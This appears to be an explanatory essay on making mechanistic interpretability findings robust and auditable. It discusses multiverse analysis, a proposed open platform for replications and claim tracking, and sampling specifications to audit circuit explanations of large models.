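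A rule against indefensible options helps only if people agree on what is defensible. Short et al. (2026) note in their guide to multiverse analysis that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) recommends asking other researchers to help choose the specifications. Before anyone sees a result for F, the researcher could ask five colleagues, including one who doubts her claim, to list the analyses they would accept.

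### A proposal for auditable interpretability

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan et al., July 2026) proposes more permanent outside scrutiny. Its main example is the conflict between Chughtai's and Stander's explanations, which had both passed peer review. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

The proposal has three parts. An online platform would let people post replications, negative results and criticisms that don't fit into papers, at any time. Researchers would use this evidence to debate and revise written guidelines, such as testing activation patching on several kinds of prompt and recording how the outcome varies. A tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption proved false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone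 following it.

Lan and colleagues expect some researchers to object that standards would restrict a young field. They reply that guidelines should set only minimal requirements and stay open to revision, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They also concede that the platform has no users yet and that they have not settled who would govern the guidelines or how to enforce them.

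The platform could fix a weakness in Mahale's filing rule, which lets the company that files an explanation choose the specifications. Mahale requires a published source for each option, but a company could cite only favourable sources. On an open platform, critics could add the options the company left out.

Computing time would still limit how many specifications anyone could run. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time for their main set of 75 circuits, in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. An auditor of a larger model could instead draw a random sample from the full list of specifications. A sample with 100 specifications that yield a circuit would let the auditor estimate the share of the most common statement to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish Mahale's 41 per cent from the required 80.
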